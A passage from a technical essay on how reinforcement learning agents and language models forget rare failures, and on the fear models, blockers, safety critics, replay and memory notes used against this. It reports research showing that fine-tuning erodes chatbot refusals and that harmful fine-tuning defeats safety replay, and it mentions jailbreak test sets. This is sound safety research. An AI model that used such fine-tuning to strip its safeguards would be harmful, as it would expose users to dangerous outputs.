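Most of the concerns about oversampling failures don't apply to the fear model. Its labels are fixed, not bootstrapped, so an error in its output for one state can't affect the label of another. It also doesn't have to represent both 45.3 points and −100 points with the same weights, as the Q-network does. Training on safe states can still interfere with its output for similar danger states, but danger states make up half of every batch, and training on them corrects the interference.

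The price is that the output is no longer a probability, although Lipton and colleagues describe it as one. Let $q$ be the true chance that a visit to some state leads to failure within the fear radius, and let $\pi$ be the share of all stored states that carry the danger label. A classifier that fits balanced batches perfectly gives

$$\frac{F}{1-F} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If one stored state in 1,000 is dangerous, the outputs are as follows:

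| True chance of failure | Output of the fear model |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.99 |

The penalties rank states in the right order, but a state with a 1% risk of failure gets 91% of the penalty for certain failure. That may be acceptable beside a stairwell, but setting $\lambda$ according to how bad a failure is won't make the agent weigh risks correctly. Someone who knows $\pi$ could convert the output back into a probability by dividing its odds by 999, but the algorithm does not do this.

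### What the two theorems guarantee

An agent that pays a penalty for being near danger may give up some reward. The first theorem limits how much. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward per step of policy $\pi$, and $J_F(\pi)$ its average after the fear penalties are subtracted. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that an optimal policy $\pi^*$ is in the danger zone with probability at most $\epsilon$, and call the best policy under the penalty $\pi_F$. Then

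$$J(\pi^*) - \lambda\epsilon \;\le\; J_F(\pi_F) \;\le\; J(\pi_F) \;\le\; J(\pi^*)$$

The agent loses at most the penalty $\lambda$ times the chance $\epsilon$ that an optimal policy is in the danger zone. This is because the original optimal policy incurs at most $\lambda\epsilon$ in penalties. The best policy under the penalty must score at least as well as the original one with penalties included, and removing the penalty can only raise its score.

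In the corridor, the best plan spends half its time on square 5, so $\epsilon = 0.5$. With $\lambda = 2.5$, the bound on the loss is 1.25 points per step, and the robot loses 1, going from 4.5 to 3.5. (The rewards here go up to 5, but dividing everything by 5 changes nothing.) With $\lambda = 1$, the bound is 0.5. The robot still goes to square 5, so it loses nothing and falls as often as before. The theorem therefore limits how much reward the robot loses by being cautious, but not how often it fails.

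The bound also describes the best possible policy under the penalty, which a trained network may never find or may lose after finding it, and losing a good policy was the original problem. The bound is only useful if $\lambda\epsilon$ is small. In Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 40, while the reward is at most 1 per turn. The bound is then uninformative unless an optimal player spends less than 2.5% of its time in the danger zone.

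The second theorem deals with an imperfect fear model $\hat F$ that the agent has learned from $N$ labelled states. It also lets the agent plan with a smaller discount factor, $\gamma' \le \gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average loss of return is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\lambda(1-\gamma)\left(d+\ln(1/\delta)\right)}{(1-\gamma')N} + \frac{\gamma-\gamma'}{1-\gamma'}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. If the two discount factors are equal, the last term vanishes and the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, so more labels reduce the harm from the fear model's errors. However, the proof contains a constant of 3,200, so for a family with a VC dimension of 1,000, the agent needs over 3.2 million labels before the bound on the error rate drops below 100%.

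A more basic difficulty is where the labels come from. The theorem assumes that they are a fair sample of the states the agent now visits, but the agent collected them under earlier policies. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge part of this in an appendix, where they add the term

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma'}\int\left|\omega_{t+1}(s)-\omega_t(s)\right|ds$$

Here $\omega_t(s)$ is how often the agent visits state $s$ under the policy it derives from the fear model after update $t$. Extra labels don't reduce this term. It becomes small only when the policy stops changing, which they expect to happen as successive fear models become more alike. The balanced batches also depart from the assumption, and the appendix does not cover them. The bound also averages the classifier's errors over visits, so missing the danger at a rarely visited stairwell adds almost nothing to the bound.

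### Results on two toy tasks and three Atari games

In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5, no agent with intrinsic fear fell after its first 14 runs of the game, while an otherwise identical DQN kept falling.

Cart-Pole was harder. Lipton and colleagues first tried a short fear radius, and results varied greatly, with some agents surviving for millions of steps and others failing many times. In the bad runs, the fear model signalled danger only in the last five moves, too late to keep the pole from falling. In the better runs, it often output values between 0.1 and 0.5, which may have given the agent a gradual signal to respond to. With a radius of 20, the agents far outperformed plain DQN. The radius has to be long enough for the agent to recover, so a designer needs to know roughly how long recovery takes.

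In the Atari experiments, every lost life counted as a catastrophe, the radius was 5 and the fear factor was 0.5. In *Asteroids*, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher than DQN and lost fewer lives. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, plain DQN never scored within the time limit, whereas the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. This large gain has little to do with forgetting, since the DQN agent had never learned anything it could forget. The penalty seems to have helped by giving feedback long before the first point.

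The most awkward result for intrinsic fear came from *Seaquest*, where the player shoots fish, avoids touching them and surfaces for oxygen. Intrinsic fear raised the score considerably, but the agent died about as often as DQN. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a way to trade deaths for points. This is plausible because the total penalty for five steps in the danger zone is at most 2.5, so if the rewards were clipped to 1 in the usual way, shooting three fish would outweigh it. A radius of five steps may also be too short for a player running out of oxygen far below the surface.

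These results are good evidence that intrinsic fear can help, but weaker evidence about why. The experiments don't separate the effect of the fear model's long memory from the effect of having any penalty near danger. Training the same fear model only on recent states would have shown how much the memory contributes.

### A classifier that blocks actions

Intrinsic fear works only if the Q-network learns from the penalty. Saunders and colleagues removed that dependence by letting the classifier overrule the agent. First, a human watches the agent play a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent is about to cause a catastrophe, the human substitutes a safe action and the agent receives a penalty. A network called the blocker then learns to imitate the human's decisions and permanently takes over the human's role. If the agent later forgets the penalty and tries the same mistake again, the blocker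 can still intervene.

The blocker's threshold was set low enough to let no catastrophe through, so it also blocked some safe actions. The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or in Space Invaders, where a catastrophe meant shooting their own defensive barriers, and they still learned to play well. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong blocker also worked without retraining on other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

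In Road Runner, the agent has to keep clear of a pursuing coyote, and dying on the first level counted as a catastrophe. The blocker cut deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but did not eliminate them. An early version failed when the agent reached situations unlike those in the blocker's training data. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the agent's death rate was 20 times lower with the retrained blocker.

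These were catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment, so the human needed no skill at the game. Conceding a point in Pong is different, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier. The human's time is the other constraint. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe the agent attempts, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of examples the blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that skilled would take 110 days. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, with walking off a ledge as the catastrophe, they estimate at least a year, since an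 agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges.

Labels are therefore easiest to collect while the agent still makes many mistakes. Saunders and colleagues suggest having the agent seek out catastrophes early on, while a human is there to block them, or having it practise finding them in a simulator.

### Safety critics, which bootstrap again

A fixed radius forces the designer to choose how far ahead the classifier should look. Safety critics estimate the discounted chance of failure over the whole future instead. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one with the rule

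$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \left(1-I(s)\right)\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right]$$

where $I(s)$ is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. The agent rejects actions whose estimated risk is above a threshold and picks another.

This brings back bootstrapping, so an error in one state can spread to the states before it. The damage should be milder than in ordinary Q-learning, because the true values lie between 0 and 1 and the rule contains no maximum to bias the estimates upward. But bootstrapping also lets the critic learn about dangers many steps ahead without a label for each one.

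According to Srinivasan and colleagues, the critic becomes too pessimistic if it trains on everything the agent has ever done, because even a careful action may have come just before a careless one, but it has few failures to learn from if it trains only on careful behaviour. They therefore train it on data gathered while it was filtering the agent's actions, and choose actions it rates just below the danger threshold. This keeps the agent testing the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

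The agent first trains the critic in an environment where failures are tolerable, then moves on to a harder task. A four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second before it had to reach 0.4. It fell in about 5% of episodes while learning the faster gait, and an agent without the critic fell about three times as often. In a simpler task, crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the failure rate was 1%. When a robot hand had to rotate a cube, it dropped the cube less often with the critic than with any other method tested, but an unconstrained agent rotated it better.

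The method's safety guarantee depends on strong assumptions. One is that the critic is exactly right for every state and action it was trained on. Another is that the first task covers every state and action that comes up in the second, so the shift in the state distribution never takes the agent beyond its earlier data.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deliberately make the critic overestimate risk. Their training rule raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would take and lowers it for actions in the data, so untried actions may look more dangerous than they are. This bias helps because it works in the opposite direction from the errors that send the robot back to the stairs, which are overestimates of reward for actions it no longer takes. The agent draws up to 100 candidate actions to find one whose estimated risk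 is below the threshold. It had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods for safe exploration.

They also bound the probability of failure after each policy update. Writing $h$ for $1/(1-\gamma)$, the bound is

$$P_{\text{fail}} \le p + e - hb + \gamma h^2 c\sqrt{2\delta}$$

Here $p$ is the failure rate the designer allows, $e$ is sampling error, $b$ is how much the critic overestimates, $\delta$ limits how far one update can change the policy, and $c$ is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state. Unlike the intrinsic fear theorems, this result is about failures, but the bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $c = 0.1$, the last term is 140, and an overestimate of 0.1 subtracts only 10. In the experiments, agents failed quite often early in training even with $p = 0$, because the critic was not yet accurate. After about 500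 episodes, the average failure rate was quickly falling below the thresholds.

### Recovery RL

Rejecting a dangerous action helps little if the agent has no good alternative. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses two policies, a task policy trained to maximize reward and a recovery policy trained only to reduce risk. When the safety critic's risk estimate for the task policy's action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

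Their critic also bootstraps, and its discount factor works much like a fear radius. In one navigation task, the discount was 0.8 and the threshold was 0.3. A failure that is certain to happen in five steps has a value of $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, which triggers a recovery, but one that is certain to happen in six steps has a value of 0.26, which does not.

Before the agent starts its task, the critic trains on a set of deliberate failures. In one task, a robot arm had to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it. The training data for that task had 20,000 transitions, 363 of them with violations, but the method still worked well with only 1,000 transitions. Performance was much worse without this early training. Stopping all later updates to the critic and the recovery policy did much less harm. This is encouraging for an agent that will later avoid failures, because most of the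 benefit came from data collected beforehand.

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations during training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation. It was three times as high on a real surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, although they ran each method only three times there. They also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened:

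| Task | Recovery policy without a model of the environment | Recovery policy that plans with a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Maze, from images | 72% | 58% |
| Real robot, from images | 0% | Not tested |

A high figure means the critic gave a warning but the recovery failed, perhaps because the warning came too late. On the real robot, the critic missed the danger every time. A better danger model would have helped there, but in the first two tasks the agent mainly needed earlier warnings or a better recovery method.

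Later work has found the same weakness. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes agents that switch between a goal-seeking policy and a safety policy. With one safety policy, the agents made no mistakes in three runs, and with the worst they made more than 25. In Cart-Pole, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch came too late. In a typical case, the critics disagreed widely just before the failure, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in those states.

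*SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that the recovery policy succeeded only 70% to 91% of the time in Ant, a simulated task with a four-legged robot, compared with 97% to 100% on two other robots. Versions of Recovery RL and a similar method failed to learn the Ant task. With these methods and with plain PPO, the robot fell between 38,000 and 55,000 times. An agent that relies on recovery keeps returning to unsafe states, the recovery keeps failing, and the agent never learns to avoid those states itself. The paper's new method reached its target score in all ten runs, with about a tenth as many falls as the other methods that used recovery. On another robot, it still did worse with the recovery policy switched off.

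### When the policy and the world change

A danger model preserves old failures even after the circumstances that caused them have changed. Suppose half the robot's danger buffer consists of visits to square B beside the stairs, where it used to fall. It now passes B safely every day, and B makes up 1% of its safe buffer. A perfectly fitted fear model outputs $0.5/(0.5+0.01) \approx 0.98$ for B. A million more safe visits won't lower that figure as long as the two shares stay the same. Blocking off the stairwell won't lower it either, so somebody would have to clear the danger buffer by hand.

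Bootstrapped critics can adapt better in principle. Recovery RL's critic estimates risk using the action the agent's current policy would take in the next state, so an old record of a step towards the stairs can receive a lower risk once the robot has learned to turn back. For the same reason, its estimates can drift as the Q-network's do. *EigenSafe* (2025) adds that learned safety critics often reflect one measure of risk and don't match the actual probability of staying safe.

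Ju and colleagues keep fixed labels but multiply a danger label's weight by 0.95 for every step between the state and the failure, so a label 25 steps before a fall has a weight of about 0.28. Four fifths of each training batch comes from the unsafe buffer. Five networks predict safety separately, and the system gives most weight to the pessimistic predictions. It then adjusts the robot's action just enough to stop the predicted safety from dropping too fast. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the predictor was harder to train and made the robot too cautious on unfamiliar ground.

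The robot stayed upright more often than one trained with PPO alone when the experimenters pushed it or disturbed its actions. The predictor had trained on flat ground, where it missed 8% of the unsafe cases under strong pushes. On uneven ground it missed 18%. SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor for humanoid robots, went from 17% to 25% in the same test. (The paper also gives accuracies of only about 60%, which don't fit these error rates, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact figures.) Keeping the old falls in a separate buffer did not prepare the network for ground it had never trained on.

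All these classifiers also need examples of failure before they can predict it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that an agent that learns only from its own experience must fail a few times. Thananjeyan and colleagues staged hundreds of failures in advance, and Srinivasan and colleagues let the agent fail where it did no harm. In Pong, though, the human recognised the danger before any catastrophe happened, so the classifier could learn from attempts alone. Saunders and colleagues propose calling the human back whenever an agent nears a part of its world that it hasn't visited. That would save most of the human's labour, but the system that decides when to call the human must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

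## Do language-model agents forget failures too, and does replay help them?

Developers train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, and then often train it further on other tasks, such as coding or customer service. The new data usually contain no harmful requests, so the model gets no more practice at refusing them, much as the careful robot gets no more practice at the stairs.

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Many of the reinforcement learning methods that developers use on these models learn no value function. GRPO, a common one, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and gives answer $i$ the advantage

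$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

It then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. No target contains another estimate, so one wrong value can't inflate the next the way it did in the corridor. But the weights are still shared, and the training data still shift as the model's answers change. Sanati and colleagues found forgetting in generative models as well as in value learners, so removing the value function doesn't prevent it.

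GRPO also has a missing-data problem. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Suppose a model gives in to some harmful request once in 1,000 attempts and the algorithm samples eight answers at a time. Only 0.8% of the groups will contain a failure, and the rest won't train the model to keep refusing.

### How quickly refusal goes

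In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmless examples. The models gave almost no unsafe answers to harmful requests before the fine-tuning, but afterwards they gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7% of them. The same kind of fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only about 10% in a model trained to answer science questions.

One explanation is that a few of the harmless examples have gradients that conflict with refusal, which is the interference between two states described earlier. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the examples with the most conflict, on those with the least, and on a random selection. All three did comparable damage, so removing the conflicting examples wouldn't have saved the refusals. (The gradients also change during training, so a conflict score computed at the start may be a poor guide to what happens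 later.)

They then looked inside the damaged models. The signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying started to grow earlier and ended up higher. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Starting each answer with a fixed, refusal-like phrase cut unsafe answers by 50% without changing the weights. The fine-tuning had therefore overridden most of what the models had learned about harmful requests, not erased it. This resembles the shallow forgetting that Hetherington and Seidenberg found, in which a network quickly relearned what it seemed to have lost.

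It also suggests that a little replay could help a lot. Unlike the robot's owner, developers can keep a file of harmful requests and test the model on them before anyone uses it, so they can find out that it has forgotten how to handle them before anyone gets hurt.

Limiting how the weights change helps for a while. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, reduced the early loss of refusal. So did a training method that avoids solutions sensitive to small weight changes. Both gave less protection as the fine-tuning data grew.

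### Staying close to the original model

Guo and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers. Reinforcement learning tends to do less damage, and *RL's Razor* offers an explanation based on how far the model moves from its starting point. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original policy $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned policy $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

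$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}\right]$$

This measure is zero if the model's answers $y$ have the same probabilities as before. Computing it requires no data from the old tasks, which is useful when nobody can list everything the model could do.

Researchers trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions or tool use, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the old abilities barely changed as the new one improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial losses in the old abilities. The two methods differed in the same way when the researchers trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested it on opening and closing drawers.

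For a cleaner test, they trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then on the digits alone. The new task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so many different policies could score perfectly. A curve fitted to the KL measure explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the size of the weight changes, scaled by importance much as in EWC, explained 58%. In the language models, the KL measure explained 71%.

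An example shows why reinforcement learning moves a model less than imitation does. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, A and B, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If it samples its own answers and trains only on the correct ones, it ends up giving A 75% of the time and B 25%. If it imitates a teacher who always answers B, it ends up always giving B. Both policies are always right, but the second is much further from the original. *RL's Razor* proves that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning of this kind converges to the always-correct policy closest to the original. The proof measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, but the reversed divergence predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit experiment.

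The distribution the model learns seems to matter more than the algorithm. When the experimenters calculated which labels would minimize the divergence and used them for supervised fine-tuning, the network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. Training on wrong answers made little difference to forgetting. A model trained only on its own correct answers kept its old abilities about as well as one trained with GRPO, while a model that also learned from another model's mistakes forgot about as much as one trained with supervised fine-tuning.

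*Retaining by Doing* reached the same conclusion about a model's own data. The table shows its results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each result gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. REINFORCE is an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO.

| New task | Supervised fine-tuning | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
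| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

The two studies disagree about the KL measure, which did not always predict forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*. One experiment there fits the theory especially badly. It fine-tuned the original model on its own correct answers, which by the argument above are the closest possible training data, yet the model forgot severely. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented this. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed set of answers pushes a model beyond the distribution they came from.

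We can learn little about refusal from either study. *Retaining by Doing* included two safety tests but averaged their results with those from the other tasks, and none of the six language benchmarks in *RL's Razor* tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Both studies also used only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Mixing old examples into new training

The most direct form of replay mixes some of the earlier training data into the new data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested this by adding about 30 examples from each model's original fine-tuning data to whatever a later user supplied. One model had learned during pretraining to pause regularly and reflect on safety, and it also used a modified chat template at test time to reduce forgetting. It complied with almost no unsafe requests after harmless fine-tuning, and still seldom complied after deliberately harmful fine-tuning.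 Two comparison models given the same kind of replay complied with more than 75% of unsafe requests after the harmful fine-tuning. Thirty examples may be enough to preserve a robust habit, but they clearly can't protect every model against harmful fine-tuning.

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a much larger mixture. Jupiter-N is a version of Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters, further trained in Welsh, British culture and using a computer terminal. About 22% of the training examples were included to preserve old skills. Some came from Nemotron's own training data, and the unmodified model generated others. The examples for old skills were shorter than the terminal recordings, so by my count they made up only about 10% of the tokens.

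Jupiter-N gained 18 points on a Welsh science test and 9 on terminal tasks, and its score on school maths problems stayed at about 94%. Its safety did not get worse on AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks such as fraud and cyberattacks. Its harm score, where lower is better, fell from 78.6% to 73.4% without step-by-step reasoning and from 55.4% to 53.8% with it. But the original model already carried out a large share of the malicious tasks, so it had less refusal behaviour to lose than the models Guo and colleagues tested.

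We also can't tell how much the replay contributed, because Drayson did not train a 120-billion-parameter version without it. Jupiter-N was also trained with LoRA, which reduces forgetting by itself. In trials with a 4-billion-parameter model, new training without replay lowered the score for following instructions from 88.7% to 86.1%, and adding replay brought it back to 88.2%. The maths score fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without replay and to 81.1% with it. The replayed examples were conversations and instructions, so these results are consistent with replay protecting the skills used in those examples and little else. However, Drayson changed other settings between these runs, so they aren't a controlled comparison.

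### Practising recovery from unsafe reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and it can turn harmful partway through. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, store the beginnings of such chains and make the model practise getting out of them. The method works as follows:

1. A separate guard model labels each token of the reasoning as safe or unsafe.
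2. If two labels in a row are unsafe, the system cuts the reasoning off at the first unsafe token and stores the prompt and that partial reasoning in a buffer.
3. Later, the model starts from the stored text and continues it several times.
4. A continuation earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is safe and 0 if it isn't. For harmless prompts, the answer must also not be a refusal.

Unlike a recording of a fall, the stored text supplies only the starting point. The current model writes everything after that and gets a new reward for it. The equivalent for the robot would be to put it back on square B and let it practise turning round. That would be risky for the robot, but a language model can return to any earlier state by rereading the text, and nobody acts on its answer during training.

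Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 3,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The table shows results for one of the models, a 7-billion-parameter model. DAPO is the same reinforcement learning algorithm without the buffer, and RECAP trains on a fixed set of unsafe beginnings. Scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Original model | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
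| Openly harmful requests (HarmBench) | 23.4 | 86.1 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| Disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 48.1 | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| Reasoning subtly steered towards harm (H-CoT) | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 91.2 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 51.9 | 50.2 | 52.1 | 52.9 |

The buffer made no difference on openly harmful requests, where the model could presumably refuse from the start. It helped a lot on disguised requests, where the model was more likely to go wrong at first. The model still failed more than three quarters of the H-CoT cases.

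This is good evidence for training on a model's own recent failures, and for starting just before the failure is complete, but it is weaker evidence about forgetting. When the buffer is full, it discards its oldest entries to keep up with the model's changing mistakes. The system draws on ordinary prompts only when the buffer is empty, which suggests that entries are removed once used. The buffer is therefore more of a practice queue than a long-term memory. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the skill survives later training on something else. Failures that the guard model misses never enter the buffer.

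### Priorities that expire

Reinforcement learning for language models usually discards each answer after one update, which is wasteful when an answer involves several web searches. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reuse answers with prioritised replay, but at first this made training worse.

Out-of-date priorities were too low in the robot's buffer, because its errors had grown since it last replayed the falls, but they were too high in the language model's buffer. The language model's priority was the size of the reward, fixed when it produced the answer, so an answer with a large reward kept its high priority however much the model changed. As in CLEAR, the ratio of new to old probability, $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_\mu$, sets the weight of each old answer. For a whole answer, the ratio is the product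 of the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% less likely, the ratio is $0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$. As the new policy diverges from the old one, a few answers get very large weights and most get weights near zero.

The effective sample size measures how many new answers would be as informative as $n$ old ones:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{n}{1+\text{Var}(\rho)} \le n\,e^{-D_{\text{KL}}}$$

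Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two policies. At a divergence of 5, a thousand old answers are worth at most seven new ones. Ma and colleagues assumed that the divergence grows in proportion to the number of training steps $\Delta_i$ since the model produced answer $i$, and reduced the priority to match:

$$p_i = \left(|r_i|+\epsilon\right)e^{-\Delta_i/\tau}$$

With $\tau = 500$, their usual setting, a priority halves about every 350 steps. They compared the best score that each method reached during training:

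| Task | No replay | Prioritised replay | Prioritised replay with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by web-style search | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| Competition maths | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Box-pushing puzzle (simple) | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Crossing a frozen lake, from images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry questions with diagrams | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

Prioritised replay did clearly better with the decay on the search task and the box-pushing puzzle. The best decay rate depended on the task. With $\tau = 1{,}500$, the puzzle score was as bad as with no decay, while $\tau = 1{,}000$ worked best on a text version of the frozen lake. On two easy tasks, neither kind of replay had any real benefit.

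Two features of the comparison favor the new method. The agents with replay made two extra updates for every batch of new answers, so some of their advantage over agents trained without replay may come from the additional training. The version without decay is also weaker than the original algorithm, which recalculates a transition's priority each time the agent replays it.

The decay also makes the agent unlikely to replay rare failures once they are old. At $\tau = 500$ and the sampling exponent of 0.6 that Ma and colleagues used, the agent is about 400 times less likely to draw a failure from 5,000 steps ago than an equally severe new one. When the buffer fills, the system also deletes the entries with the lowest priority, so a failure that the model has learned to avoid will disappear even if its record is still accurate. CLEAR's correction suits such failures better because it can grow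 again if the model drifts back towards the mistake, whereas a priority based on age can only fall.

### Failures kept as notes

Many language-model agents learn without changing their weights. After a task, the agent or another model writes a short lesson, such as "check that the drawer is open first", and the system puts some or all of these lessons into the prompt for later tasks. Gradient updates can't overwrite the lessons, so in principle an agent can keep one from a single failure indefinitely, which neither the weights nor a newest-only buffer can guarantee.

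But a stored lesson does nothing unless the agent sees it, applies it in the right place and acts on it correctly, and the lesson itself may be wrong. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 cases in which an agent failed with notes at a task that it had solved three times out of three without them. They used a language model to judge the causes:

| Cause of the failure | Cases |
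|---|---|
| The note was wrong | 70 |
| The note was valid but didn't apply to this task | 41 |
| The agent misused a valid note | 45 |
| The agent followed one note and missed a better one | 28 |
| No visible link to any note | 171 |

Notes therefore contributed to about 52% of the failures. Wrong notes are hard to avoid because the only feedback is whether a task succeeded or failed, so whoever writes the note has to guess which of the many actions was responsible.

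Lee and colleagues also compared lessons from successes with lessons from failures, in a crafting game and simulated science experiments. Agents did better with lessons from failures alone than with lessons from successes alone, and best with both. But with lessons from failures alone, they failed at 9.3% and 9.4% of the tasks they could normally solve without notes, the highest rates of any combination. These rates fell to 7.1% and 8.9% when each lesson linked to the full record of the run it came from, so that the agent could check it. Across all eight test sets, the average score was 79.5 without notes, 87.0 with notes and 90.2 with linked notes. Some of the failures are due to chance, since an agent that tried again without notes failed at 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. On average, therefore, the notes prevented more of these failures than they caused.

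A wrong note can also come back after it is deleted. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a loop in which an agent follows a mistaken rule, stores the record of that run in its memory, and then derives the same rule from the record when it next writes lessons. This is the closest text memory comes to bootstrapping, because the error helps produce the evidence for itself. Their evidence is an association between earlier and later rules, which is consistent with the loop but doesn't prove it.

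Their alternative keeps only the records of what happened, writes new guidance for each task when it seems useful, and then discards it. Across three language models and three sets of tasks, it had the highest success rate in seven of nine comparisons. The effect of permanent rules varied widely between models. On household tasks in a text-based game, one method of storing rules raised one model's success rate from 70% to 88% but lowered another's from 29% to 7%.

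*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that lessons about failure do harm when they are always in view. When the researchers removed these lessons from an agent's evolving list of advice, its average reward on a simulated shopping site rose from 0.335 to 0.391, and its completion rate on recorded web tasks rose from 56% to 64%. In one case, three of these lessons kept the agent comparing products after it had found a match, and it never bought anything.

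Ji and colleagues' own system keeps the lessons out of the prompt until it detects a failure in progress, such as a repeated action, and then shows the agent at most five matching lessons. It stores a new lesson only after checking that the agent has recovered. This raised the reward on the shopping site to 0.495. They also copied the agent's state at 200 of the points where the system intervened, and continued one copy with help and the other without. The agent recovered in 60.5% of cases with help and in 33.5% without. Its final score was higher with help in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and the same in 101.

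Showing a lesson only when something has started to go wrong works for an agent that is searching in circles, because it still has time to recover. It would be too late for the robot, which needs the note about the stairs before it steps forward from square B. A text memory for catastrophes would therefore have to detect danger in advance, which is what the fear model is for.

Other work suggests that agents don't reliably learn from records of failure. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents records of past attempts and found that missing or poorly matched records could make the agents worse at new tasks. Learning from their own failed attempts helped agents in some environments but not in others. Error messages from earlier in the same task may also do harm. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) found that agents succeeded less often after errors, though hard tasks cause both more errors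 and more failures. To address this, the researchers trained agents to make fewer errors.
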